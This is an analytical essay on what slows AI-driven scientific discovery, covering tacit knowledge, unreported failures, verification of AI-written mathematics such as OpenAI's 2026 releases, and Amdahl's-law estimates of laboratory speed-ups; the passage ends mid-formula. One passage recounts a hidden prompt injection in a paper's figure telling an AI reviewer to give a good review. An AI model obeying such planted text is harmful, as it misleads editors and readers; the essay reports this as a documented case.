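The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the word "tacit" for knowledge that people can use but cannot fully explain. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies his idea to laboratories. An experienced researcher may see at once that a result looks too clean, or that a curve has the wrong shape, without being able to explain exactly how. If nobody can put this knowledge into words, it will not be in any collection of documents.

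In a classic study in the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins examined British laboratories that were trying to build a TEA laser, a type of gas laser that a Canadian laboratory had already built successfully. He found that no laboratory succeeded using written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had a working laser.

The case shows that documents can be insufficient even when written by experts who want to explain their work. Tacit knowledge can still be learned, since it did pass from one laboratory to another. The Canadian team had nobody to copy, so people can also acquire it by trial and error. An AI system could therefore get it by watching skilled people, questioning them, or running its own experiments, though experiments may be much slower than the other two.

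Some unwritten knowledge could be put into words, but people had no reason to publish it. Bisht and colleagues give the example of the search for solid battery electrolytes, the materials that carry charge inside a battery. Researchers in the field know which recipes tend to leave impurities that the published instructions don't mention, and which impressive measurements result from the shape of the sample. An interviewer could collect a lot of this by asking. In cardiology, the equivalent might be knowing which hospital's scans run slightly dark, or which drug interaction everyone on the ward watches for.

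### Failures that nobody reported

Journals prefer positive results. If 20 laboratories test a compound and only the one that sees an effect publishes, a model's training data will include one success and no failures. The model may then recommend a line of research that many groups have abandoned without publishing their results. Searching the web does not help because, as Bisht and colleagues point out, better retrieval cannot find records that don't exist.

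They cite evidence that failures are valuable as training data. In 2016, Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on previously unpublished failed attempts to make certain crystals. The model chose conditions for making new crystals more successfully than experienced chemists did. Records of the failures already existed, so collecting the data took no new experiments.

Bisht and colleagues also argue that a model trained only on successes cannot learn when to give up a hypothesis. Ding and Li (2025) found that language models doing simulated research could extend known results but consistently missed anomalies that should have made them abandon an idea. This finding fits the argument, but the models might have missed the anomalies for another reason, such as training that rewards agreement.

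Proposed remedies include journals that accept negative results, funders that require researchers to deposit failed experiments, and a public register where AI systems record each hypothesis before testing it. All three would mainly capture future failures. Past failures are preserved only in notebooks and people's memories, and if both are gone, someone has to repeat the experiment.

### Recording people at work

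Davidson suggests how quickly the world could collect unwritten skill if it wanted to. For each job, 1,000 people would record their screens and wear head-mounted cameras for four months. That gives

1,000 people × 4 months ÷ 12 = 333 years of experience

or "300 years' worth", as he rounds it. For skills specific to one role, he expects AI to learn more slowly by shadowing the person who has them, as an apprentice does.

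Davidson's estimate assumes an AI system that learns from experience about as efficiently as a person. Today's models are far less efficient, but he expects this gap to close first through a software intelligence explosion, a hypothesised period in which AI systems improve AI software ever faster on a roughly fixed stock of chips. The table shows how much the estimate depends on learning efficiency, using ten years as a rough figure for the experience behind a human expert.

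| People who record | Time to record 10 years of experience | Time to record 333 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 days | 4 months |
| 100 | 5 weeks | 3.3 years |
| 20 | 6 months | 17 years |
| 1 | 10 years | 333 years |

If the system needs only ten years of experience, recording can supply it in six months even for a speciality with 20 practitioners. If it needs 333 years, recording is quick only for jobs that many people do.

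The amount of data would be manageable for one job but enormous for all of them. At 1,800 working hours a year, 333 years come to 600,000 hours. Villalobos and colleagues count a second of video as about 30 tokens, so each job would produce 65 billion tokens. The example model, which reads 333 billion tokens a day, would read them in five hours. Assuming 10,000 jobs and specialities, there would be 10 million recorders and 650 trillion tokens, about twice the estimated stock of public text. The same model would need more than five years to read everything once, or about six months with ten times as many chips and no slowdown.

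Recording many people for a short time would also miss outcomes that take years to appear. If a thousand cardiologists recorded for four months, a complication that each of them meets once in ten years would turn up about 33 times, but no recording would follow a patient for longer than four months. A rural doctor who can tell which patients will stop taking their tablets learned this by seeing the same people year after year. The recordings would show the doctor's judgement but not whether it proved right. Linking them to old medical records would help where those exist.

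Cameras also don't record touch. For catheter work, the recorders would need force sensors on their instruments, and somebody would have to design and approve the sensors before the four months could begin.

### Why recording might take years

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy research group GovAI, had already argued that such data would be slow to collect. In *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), he observes that for most jobs the written record describes the work without showing the steps. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Learning more efficiently from each example doesn't help if there are no examples of the steps to learn from.

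Davidson's recorders would create the missing examples, so the disagreement is mainly about how long that takes. In a footnote, Reed considers a similar plan, in which an AI company builds its own factories and pays the workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. He thinks this may well happen, but that progress would then depend on how fast the company could expand in the physical economy.

Transformer reports Reed's example of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, in which every employee wears a camera, narrates the work and answers the AI's questions when it runs into problems. Reed expects that developers would first need months of recordings, that their first attempt would fail, and that learning to use this new kind of data would take more time. He thinks such delays would add up to several years. His objection is about the number of attempts needed, since a company of that size could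 easily supply 1,000 people to make recordings.

The number of rounds could explain most of the difference between the two estimates. If each round takes four months of recording and two months of training and testing, a job that needs one round takes six months and a job that needs six takes three years. Neither Davidson nor Reed offers data on how many rounds a job would need. Reed's expectation seems more realistic for the first few jobs, since developers rarely get a new kind of training data right the first time. Later jobs could go faster because the developers would have learned what to record.

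Reed also claims, crediting Hayek, that some information doesn't exist until people respond to a product or an offer. For example, nobody knows how customers will react to a new kind of shop until it opens. This is a good reason to doubt that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could learn to run a business. It matters less for the collective threshold, which covers only what experts already know.

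Expert time is another constraint. Trajectory Labs builds reinforcement-learning environments (simulated tasks with an automatic score) for AI companies. Some of these environments train models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides hostile instructions in text the model reads. Building them takes specialists in such attacks, and the company's chief executive, Peter McIntyre, told Transformer that there are "only so many" of the best ones to hire. He added that recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current training methods to use directly, and that rushing the process produces "slop".

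McIntyre sells carefully built environments, so he benefits if people believe that recordings can't replace them. But he also knows how long the work takes. Reed cites an account by another supplier, Mechanize, in which one engineer spends a week on each environment. At that rate, if a medical speciality needed 2,000 environments and 20 leading specialists were willing to build them, it would take them 100 weeks of full-time work. More money would help to recruit more specialists, but training new ones takes years.

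### Knowledge that companies keep to themselves

Companies have a great deal of written knowledge that outsiders cannot read, including the results of drug projects they dropped. A model could absorb these files in days, but persuading the owners to share them would take longer, because they may fear that an AI company will sell their expertise to competitors. Davidson acknowledges that owners normally refuse today, and that AI companies win business customers by promising never to train on their data.

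He replies first that an AI company could buy the data for more than the owner could ever earn from them, perhaps paying in its own shares, because a system trained on many firms' data would be worth far more than any one firm. His second reply, which he finds more convincing, is that the AI company could train a version of its model on one firm's data for that firm's use alone. Once one company in a competitive industry had such a system, its rivals would find it hard to do without one.

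A footnote in the Forethought essay shows how the first reply could fail even if everyone would gain. Three firms supply bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches, and each earns $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise to $9, or $3 each if split equally. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third firm controls the scarce ingredient and takes $4, leaving the sellers with $1 between them. Any firm would therefore do better by refusing while the others sold. A binding agreement among all three would solve the problem. Davidson is unsure how realistic the example is.

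The second reply addresses whether AI could automate the work, which is what Davidson is trying to forecast, rather than whether a system could reach the collective threshold. With exclusive arrangements, a thousand systems might each know one company's secrets while none knew them all, leaving the knowledge as divided as it is now. Davidson guesses that in competitive industries AI will learn to do most work within a year of the software intelligence explosion.

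Hospitals and defence laboratories face less competitive pressure and more legal restrictions. Davidson doubts the law is a strong barrier, since companies already share sensitive data with cloud providers and AI could remove protected details. He accepts, though, that it could cause real delays in heavily regulated industries. Data owners also have reasons to wait. Reed thinks they have far more bargaining power than they realise, and if he is right, the last important collection could sell for a very high price.

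### How long each gap might take to close

The ranges below are judgements based on the figures above. Each starts when somebody begins the work with serious funding.

| What is missing | Kind of gap | Low | High | Reason for the high figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More text about published findings | quantity | no delay | 1 year | obtaining full texts and writing study versions |
| Examples from leading experts | quality | 6 months | 3 years | few suitable experts in each field |
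| Unwritten skills that many people share | coverage | 6 months | 3 years | about six rounds of recording |
| Unwritten skills that few people have | coverage | 1 year | 10 years | one or two people to learn from |
| Unreported failures | coverage | 1 year | 10 years | lost results that somebody has to obtain again |
| Company secrets | coverage | 1 year | no limit | owners who refuse to sell |

The specialist threshold depends on the first two rows, and the collective threshold on all six. Some owners may never share their knowledge at any price, so a usable estimate for the collective threshold has to leave that knowledge out.

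The ten-year estimate for rare skills is based on a system that learns from about as much experience as a person does. If it needed even a thousand times as much, 20 specialists would have to record their work for 500 years. Better learning methods would therefore save far more time for these skills than more cameras would.

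## Checking that what the system has learned is true and new

Anything a system learns from papers, recordings of experts or its own reasoning is only a claim until someone checks it. The collective and discovery thresholds both count verified knowledge, so unchecked claims bring a system no closer to either. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies began to publish mathematical claims faster than mathematicians could check them, so mathematics is the clearest example of how long claims could go unchecked.

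### How fields check a claim

| Check | Typical time | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof in Lean | hours to months to write, far less to run | the formal statement follows from the axioms | whether it is the intended statement, and whether it matters |
| Rerunning code | minutes to days | the reported numbers follow from the data and the program | whether the data are sound and the analysis suits the question |
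| Peer review | weeks to years | experts found no fatal fault | faults they missed, including invented data |
| Replication | months to years | the effect appears again when others repeat the experiment | whether the explanation is right |
| Clinical trial | years | the treatment causes the benefit in the patients studied | rare harms, and other kinds of patient |

Most of these times are rough judgements. The upper figure for peer review comes from the mathematician Melissa Lee, who writes in Information Age (2026), an Australian computing magazine, that long technical papers can take years to referee.

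A quick check can't replace a slow one, because they establish different things. Suppose hospital records show that patients on a certain heart drug live longer. Rerunning the analysis will give the same answer every time, even if the real reason is that doctors gave the drug to healthier patients. Only an experiment that assigns the drug at random can rule that out. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, therefore expect AI to speed up fields where computers can do the checking long before it speeds up others. Programs can already predict millions of new crystal structures, but someone still has to make each crystal or run demanding calculations on it. If producing ideas becomes nearly effortless but laboratories work no faster, more ideas will sit waiting to be tested.

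### What a Lean proof leaves open

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks each step. Careful checkers also reject any proof that adds its own axioms or contains "sorry", a keyword that makes Lean accept a step without proof.

Lean's kernel cannot test whether a statement means what its author intended. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean would therefore accept a proof that a − b is never negative for natural numbers a and b, although this is false in ordinary arithmetic.

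A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof it is meant to formalise. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for this argument in Lean, the chatbot wrote a proof with the correct factors. Lean accepted it, which confirmed that the theorem is true but did not reveal the error in the written proof.

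Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem. That problem is to decide whether a program will ever stop, and no computer can solve it for all programs. Their result concerns the worst case, but a mathematician can still compare a particular statement with its Lean version. For a famous conjecture, this may mean reading only a few lines and the definitions they use.

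A proof can be far too long to read. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The mathematician Levent Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November after working with Anthropic's Claude, and released it as a short note and a Lean formalisation of reportedly 17 million lines. Reading the formalisation at ten seconds a line would take 26 working years. If the theorem is stated correctly in Lean and the code compiles, the theorem is true, but mathematicians would have learned little about why.

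Lean also doesn't measure importance. The sum of two random 50-digit numbers is a theorem that Lean can prove and that almost certainly nobody has stated before, and a computer could generate billions of these a day. Any count of findings for the discovery threshold therefore needs a rule about which ones matter, such as Epoch AI's requirement that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. So far, people have to apply the rule.

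### OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts fall into 372 families. According to Techno-Science, a family may contain several proofs of a result, alternative methods or further consequences. The average published result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium chat service.

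International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published the results it judged significant. If each family answers one of the 4,000 problems, about 9% of the problems led to a published result. That 9% isn't a success rate, because the other 91% would include minor results as well as failures.

The claims would be remarkable if true. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), a survey of 38 of the families, lists a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Another manuscript claims that at least six colours are needed to colour a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. A third claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis.

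About 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation. OpenAI published about half the results without full verification, according to a company representative cited in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions. Fakti.bg reports OpenAI's account that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. OpenAI had withdrawn or revised 17 of the 722 manuscripts (2.4%) within a day, before anyone could have read most of them closely.

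Mathematicians disagreed sharply about the release. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought it began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and told *Scientific American* that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people. A colleague of Lee's tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it.

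Other complaints were about how OpenAI published. Alex Townsend of Cornell University argued that the company should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT wanted a list of the problems the model had failed to solve. An independent advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies in September to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing costs. OpenAI disclosed estimated costs but not the model's name or the prompts. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to publish AI-generated mathematical writing, went further and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI, as The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports.

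### What reviewers had found by December

Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He also expects errors, some possibly serious, and worries most about the proofs without a Lean version. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through 30 manuscripts in his area. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal proof.

Xie chose the 38 families because their problems were famous, and used an AI system to read each one and pick out techniques worth reusing. Half were labelled as having a Lean formalisation of the main theorem, though the inspection was only partial in a few cases and Xie did not run any of the Lean code. Some manuscripts ran to 200 pages, and some depended on other OpenAI manuscripts that nobody had refereed. If a paper rests on five others, and each of the six has an independent 95% chance of being sound, the chance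 that its result stands is only 74% (0.95⁶).

In November, Liu reported that OSVerify, an AI checking tool that Liu and collaborators built, had found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints they tested. Infobae's overview of 29 November still mentions only the three withdrawals. The remaining 719 manuscripts may be mostly sound, or few people may have worked through them. The second explanation seems more likely, since the mathematicians Infobae cites expect that understanding the material could take months or years.

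Verification can also be delayed because a proof is kept private. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, and the committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Until then, the result does not count as verified knowledge, even if it is correct.

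### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that some quantity, such as its speed, grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved that this can happen. According to Mint, finding the solution took 88 hours and formalising and verifying it took 17, so checking took about a sixth of the total time. The formal proof, written in Lean, has about 230,000 lines.

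Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* described the proof as the solution to a Millennium Prize Problem, the second ever solved. Liu is more careful, pointing out that the proof concerns fluid pushed by an outside force, which is a different problem from the unforced one.

Bastounis and colleagues then compared the paper with its Lean code. In one lemma, the paper bounds the derivatives of a function up to order m using four additional derivatives of the input, while the Lean version needs five, so its estimate is weaker. Elsewhere, the code uses a different argument to bound a term involving the pressure and reaches a different bound. They accept that Lean establishes the theorem and do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that nobody can rely on the Lean code as a check of the written proof, which still needs referees.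 OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to the Hindustan Times.

On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted a proof of blowup without an outside force, along with 600,000 lines of Lean. They wrote the proof with a great deal of help from AI. Liu notes that nobody has independently checked it and that its numerical part is still unpublished. The unforced version is therefore still a claim, while the forced version has a formal proof that critics accept and a paper that referees have yet to confirm.

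### Whether a result is new

A proof can be correct without being new. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to The Decoder, Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation". "Open" meant only that Bloom knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed, and Weil deleted the post.

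The episode embarrassed OpenAI, but the model had done something useful. The specialist threshold requires finding forgotten solutions in scattered literature, and Terence Tao sees this sort of search as the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. It doesn't count towards the discovery threshold. Something similar happened in January 2026, after GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several Erdős problems. One of them, number 397, turned out to have appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

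Checking novelty means searching for earlier work, and a search can miss work that exists. Xie calls a technique "new" if a search turned up no precedent, but for some families the AI reader relied on directly retrieved papers and what it already knew, without a fresh search. If it had never encountered the relevant paper, it would have called an old idea new. Xie also found that some of OpenAI's manuscripts contained rediscoveries of known ideas without citing the earlier work.

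Unpublished work is even harder to rule out as a source. In August 2026, OpenAI released solutions to ten open problems, all with Lean proofs. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* covers complaints from researchers in the field who suspected that key ideas had come from their own unpublished work. In a similar dispute over the Navier–Stokes claim, Buckmaster and Alpöge, who were working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denies this. Alpöge works for Anthropic, a competitor, so both sides have a commercial interest. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it began work on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Even a rumour helps a company decide which problems are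 worth a large computing budget.

A literature search could not settle these disputes, because the evidence is in private notes, chat logs and training data, much of which only the company can inspect. Their outcome matters for a time estimate because an idea that people already had does not add to human knowledge, no matter who publishes it first.

A published total therefore has to shrink before it counts as discovery:

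discoveries = claims × share true × share new × share that matters

Suppose 90% of the 372 families are correct, 80% of the correct ones are new, and half of the new ones matter to anyone. These percentages are invented, but they would leave about 134 families that meet all three conditions.

### Calculating the backlog

If claims arrive faster than people can check them, the number waiting grows by

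growth in backlog = (claims arriving per year − checks completed per year) × years

If 42% of the 372 families in OpenAI's release have a formal proof, 216 do not. If an expert needs 40 hours to check each of those and works 1,800 hours a year, one expert would need 8,640 hours, or nearly five years, to check all 216. Each check would take about 13 times as long as the three hours of computing behind the average result.

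The total is sensitive to the assumptions. OpenAI reported 300 formalised results, which is 42% of the 719 remaining manuscripts, so the percentage may refer to manuscripts instead of families. Forty hours is also too few for a dense 200-page paper. Formalised results need some human time too, at least to read the statement, and the last row includes four hours for this.

| Assumption | Expert hours | Years for one referee |
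|---|---|---|
| 216 families at 40 hours | 8,640 | 4.8 |
| 419 manuscripts at 40 hours | 16,760 | 9.3 |
| 216 families at 200 hours | 43,200 | 24 |
| 90% of families formalised: 37 at 40 hours, 335 at 4 hours | 2,820 | 1.6 |

Mathematics has thousands of possible referees, so any of these totals would be manageable for a single release. But if companies published a batch like this every quarter, 864 families a year would arrive without a formal proof. Ten full-time referees could check 450 a year, leaving a backlog of 828 after two years. Keeping up would take 20 full-time referees.

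Referees also can't swap fields. If 20 families in one narrow area depend on two specialists who can each spare four hours a week, checking them will take 100 weeks, however many mathematicians in other areas are free. Buzzard, a leading expert, found only seven of 30 number theory manuscripts relevant to him.

Formalising results before publication is the easiest way to shrink the backlog, as the last row shows. Formalising the Navier–Stokes result took 17 hours, which suggests that AI can do this quickly even for a very hard theorem, if a company is willing to pay for the computing. Formalisation helps only where a proof is the accepted check. The definition of verified knowledge also requires acceptance by mathematicians, and Lee considers it unclear whether they will accept OpenAI's formalisations.

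### Whether AI can do the checking

AI reviewers can find errors that people and other AI systems have missed, but how many they miss themselves is much less certain. OSVerify uses one AI agent to propose possible errors in a proof and another to test whether each is real. Besides the 11 OpenAI preprints, whose mistakes OpenAI's own model had overlooked, Liu describes a number theory paper in which Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no errors over 12 rounds of review. OSVerify found an error while running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, which suggests that how a review is organised can matter more than the strength of the model.

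These are selected cases from the tool's developers. A "mistake" may be anything from a wrong constant to a fatal gap, so finding some in all 11 preprints doesn't mean that 11 theorems are false. A better test would be to plant known errors in sound proofs, then measure how many the reviewer catches and how often it objects to a correct step. False alarms matter because an expert has to check each one.

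A reviewer finds errors much more easily when told where to look. Once Bastounis and colleagues had told ChatGPT which lemma to examine, it found the mismatch between four and five derivatives in the Navier–Stokes code in under four minutes. Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about some of the October results, and it dismissed at least one as "a serious hallucination". Without an expert audit, nobody can tell whether that paper or the review is wrong.

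AI does well when it can compare a claim with an outside record. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes an audit that checked nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to work that doesn't exist. Researchers used AI to separate invented references from badly formatted ones. They found invented references in about one in 277 papers from the first weeks of 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. At ten minutes a paper, one person would have needed about 230 working years to check them all.

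The same page shows how an author can manipulate an AI reviewer. A figure in one paper contained an instruction to give the paper "a balanced but ultimately good review", written in tiny letters the same colour as the graph. A person would not notice it, but a model given the file might follow it. The publisher has retracted the paper.

A deeper problem is that the author and the reviewer may make the same mistakes. In February 2026, OpenAI attempted the ten research problems in the first round of First Proof and used exchanges between an internal model and ChatGPT to help verify the answers. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that expert feedback supported at least five of the proofs, but that another, which OpenAI had been confident in, was wrong. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

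Adding reviewers may not help much if they share the author's false beliefs. Suppose that 10% of an AI system's proofs contain a serious error and that each reviewer misses a fifth of the errors. If reviewers' misses are independent, 2% of proofs still contain an undetected error after one review and 0.4% after two. Now suppose that half of the errors come from a false belief that the author and every reviewer share, so no reviewer notices them, and that reviewers catch the other half at the same rate as before. Then 6% of proofs contain an undetected error after one review and 5.2% after two, and further reviews by copies of the same model would never bring the figure below 5%.

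Getting below that floor requires a check that doesn't depend on the same belief. Lean's kernel is one such check because it applies fixed rules rather than anything learned from the training data, but if a model misinterprets a conjecture, it can still give the kernel the wrong statement to check. A model from another company may help less than it seems to, because it was trained on much of the same text. If every model has learned the same mistaken finding from the cardiology literature, exposing the error requires a new experiment.

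## Estimating how much experiments slow discovery

An AI system that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person cannot make cells divide any faster. How much it speeds up research therefore depends on how much of a project's time is spent thinking and how much is spent waiting for physical processes.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl worked out how much faster a program runs when extra processors speed up only part of it. The same arithmetic applies to research. If a task takes up a share f of a project's time and becomes s times as fast, it now takes f/s of the original total. Adding up the tasks gives the new length of the project as a share of the old one, so

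total speed-up = 1 ÷ (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + …)

Suppose a project's time is 80% thinking and 20% laboratory work. If thinking becomes 100 times as fast and laboratory work stays the same, the overall speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.8/100 + 0.2), or about 4.8. If laboratory work also becomes 25 times as fast, the overall speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.8/100 + 0.2/25), or 62.5.

| Speed of thinking | Speed of laboratory work | Total speed-up |
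|---|---|---|
| 100 times | unchanged | 4.8 |
| 1,000 times | unchanged | 4.98 |
| instant | unchanged | 5 |
| 100 times | 2 times | 9.3 |
| 100 times | 25 times | 62.5 |

Once thinking is 100 times as fast, making it another ten times faster increases the overall speedup by less than 4%, while doubling the speed of laboratory work nearly doubles the speedup.

The formula assumes that tasks happen one after another. If a researcher writes up one experiment while the next one runs, speeding up the writing saves no time, because the researcher still has to wait for the experiment to finish. The formula also treats the list of tasks as fixed, so it understates the gain if better thinking makes some experiments unnecessary.

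### Shorter projects and more projects

Amdahl's law gives the time one project takes. More laboratories don't shorten it, but they do raise the number of findings a year:

results per year = projects under way ÷ years per project

A hundred five-year projects yield 20 results a year, and a thousand yield 200.

More laboratories are less useful when each discovery depends on the one before. For example, a treatment for heart failure might require ten discoveries in a row, each with 20 plausible candidates, of which one is right. If testing a candidate takes three months, a single laboratory that tests them one at a time would need an average of about 10.5 tries per step, or 26 years in all. Twenty laboratories that test all the candidates at once would need three months per step, or two and a half years in all. Adding more laboratories would help very little after that. They could start the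 second step early by running its experiments for every possible outcome of the first, but covering two steps this way would take 400 experiments, and covering three would take 8,000. Often this is impossible, because nobody can design the second experiment without knowing the result of the first.

An AI system that chooses experiments well needs fewer laboratories. If a tenth of the experiments people run lead to a verified finding, and half of the system's do, the system can match the world's output with a fifth as many experiments. Unless existing laboratories agreed to run those experiments, the system would still need new laboratories with a fifth of the world's capacity, which would take years to build.

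### Speed-ups in biomedical research

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, split a research project into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publication. Only one task, running the experiments, is physical. They then collected 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications. Some of these speed-ups are listed below.

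| Task | Usual time | Time with AI or automation | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing measurements of single cells | 10–20 minutes | 5 minutes | 2–4 |
| Writing an encyclopedia-style article | 10–40 hours | 8 minutes | 75–300 |
| Finding which genes are more active in one sample than another | 10–12 hours | 5 minutes | 120–140 |
| Completing a computational study | 7–14 weeks | 8 hours | 150–300 |
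| Making 20 related compounds | 120 hours | 72 hours | 1.7 |
| Heating a powder until it fuses | 2–6 hours | 10 minutes | 12–36 |
| Running 688 chemistry experiments | about 344 days | 8 days | about 40 |

Some of these speed-ups depend on how people's time is counted. The figure for the computational study divides all the hours in seven to fourteen weeks, including nights, by eight hours. If only 40-hour working weeks are counted, the speed-up is 35 to 70 times. Calendar time is the right measure for a forecast, but part of the speed-up it gives comes from software that runs overnight.

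Most of the reported speed-ups were either below 3 or very large. Hebenstreit and colleagues therefore modelled two levels of AI. For current systems they assumed that all work becomes twice as fast. For highly advanced future systems they assumed 100 times for cognitive tasks and 25 times for physical ones. They also allowed for biological processes that nobody can hurry, such as the growth of a tumour:

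total time = compressible time ÷ speed-up + incompressible time

Their example is a three-year project, about the length of a doctorate. It has 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of experiments, three of which are spent waiting for biological processes. The table gives the project's length in months.

| | Experiments unchanged | Experiments 2 times as fast | Experiments 25 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
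| **Thinking unchanged** | 36 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| **Thinking 2 times as fast** | 24 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| **Thinking 100 times as fast** | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

In the best case, the 36-month project runs ten times as fast, and the three months of waiting make up 83% of the time it still takes. The speed-up can't exceed 12, because the waiting can't be shortened and the project therefore takes at least three months.

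Three months is a short wait by medical standards. A heart-drug project might take a year of thinking, a year of laboratory work and five years of following patients, or 84 months in total. The most advanced systems in the model would cut that to 60.6 months, a 1.4-fold speed-up.

Hebenstreit and colleagues also surveyed eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led. The projects had taken six years on average, twice as long as the example, and 73% of that time went on cognitive tasks. They also asked the researchers about the speed-ups of 100 and 25. For designing experiments, all seven who answered thought the figure was too high. Seven of the eight thought it was too high for running experiments, and seven thought so for generating hypotheses. Half found it plausible for preparing manuscripts. One researcher pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain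 amount of time, and another that a three-month effect takes three months to observe.

All eight respondents rated the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools as at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or crucial. Eight is a very small sample, and they were judging machines that do not exist. Their reports of how long their own projects took are better evidence than their forecasts.

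The model probably overstates the gain from faster thinking, because it counts administration as cognitive work. Approval by an ethics committee takes 50 to 138 days on average. In one study, peer review took 17 weeks, although each reviewer spent only about six hours per round. A hundredfold speed-up would cut those 17 weeks to 29 hours, but only if journals let machines do the reviewing. Judging by the backlog of unchecked mathematics, review could get slower instead.

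### Self-driving laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. The chemistry system that ran 688 experiments in eight days shows how such laboratories save time. It handled 16 samples at once, so it ran 43 batches, or one every four and a half hours. One experiment would have taken an estimated half a day by hand. A single experiment was not much quicker than that, and most of the gain came from running 16 together and working at night. Hebenstreit and colleagues make the same point about laboratory robots in general.

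In one projection, self-driving laboratories speed up the discovery of materials and molecules by 10 to 100 times. The projected gains come from robotics (2 times), better choice of experiments (5 to 20 times), continuous operation (2 to 3 times) and faster processes (up to 100 times). Choosing experiments better reduces how many are needed, and continuous operation reduces idle time, but neither shortens an experiment that has to wait for cells to grow.

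Whole projects have sped up much less than some of their steps. One company that runs experiments remotely for customers claims to produce data in 24 hours that used to take three months, which is about 90 times as fast. It also claims to have cut the time to publication from 1.96 years to one, which is only about twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, both figures could be right if collecting data used to take about half the total time. A protein-engineering project took six months, at the low end of the usual six to twelve. Its developers thought that two months would be possible with better planning, and one to two weeks if the system never stopped. Shipping delays accounted for part of the difference.

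These laboratories are most useful when a researcher already knows what to measure and wants to measure it thousands of times. According to studies that Hebenstreit and colleagues reviewed, they are expensive to set up and hard to repair remotely, and researchers find them too inflexible for exploratory work that often changes direction.

### Whether human direction sets the limit

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies Amdahl's law to the people who direct AI systems. In this model a project consists of E decisions. For a share ν of them, the AI system cannot predict what the person would want, so the person has to specify it. The person also spends some effort, c per decision, on dividing up the work, checking it and correcting it:

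human effort = (ν + c) × E

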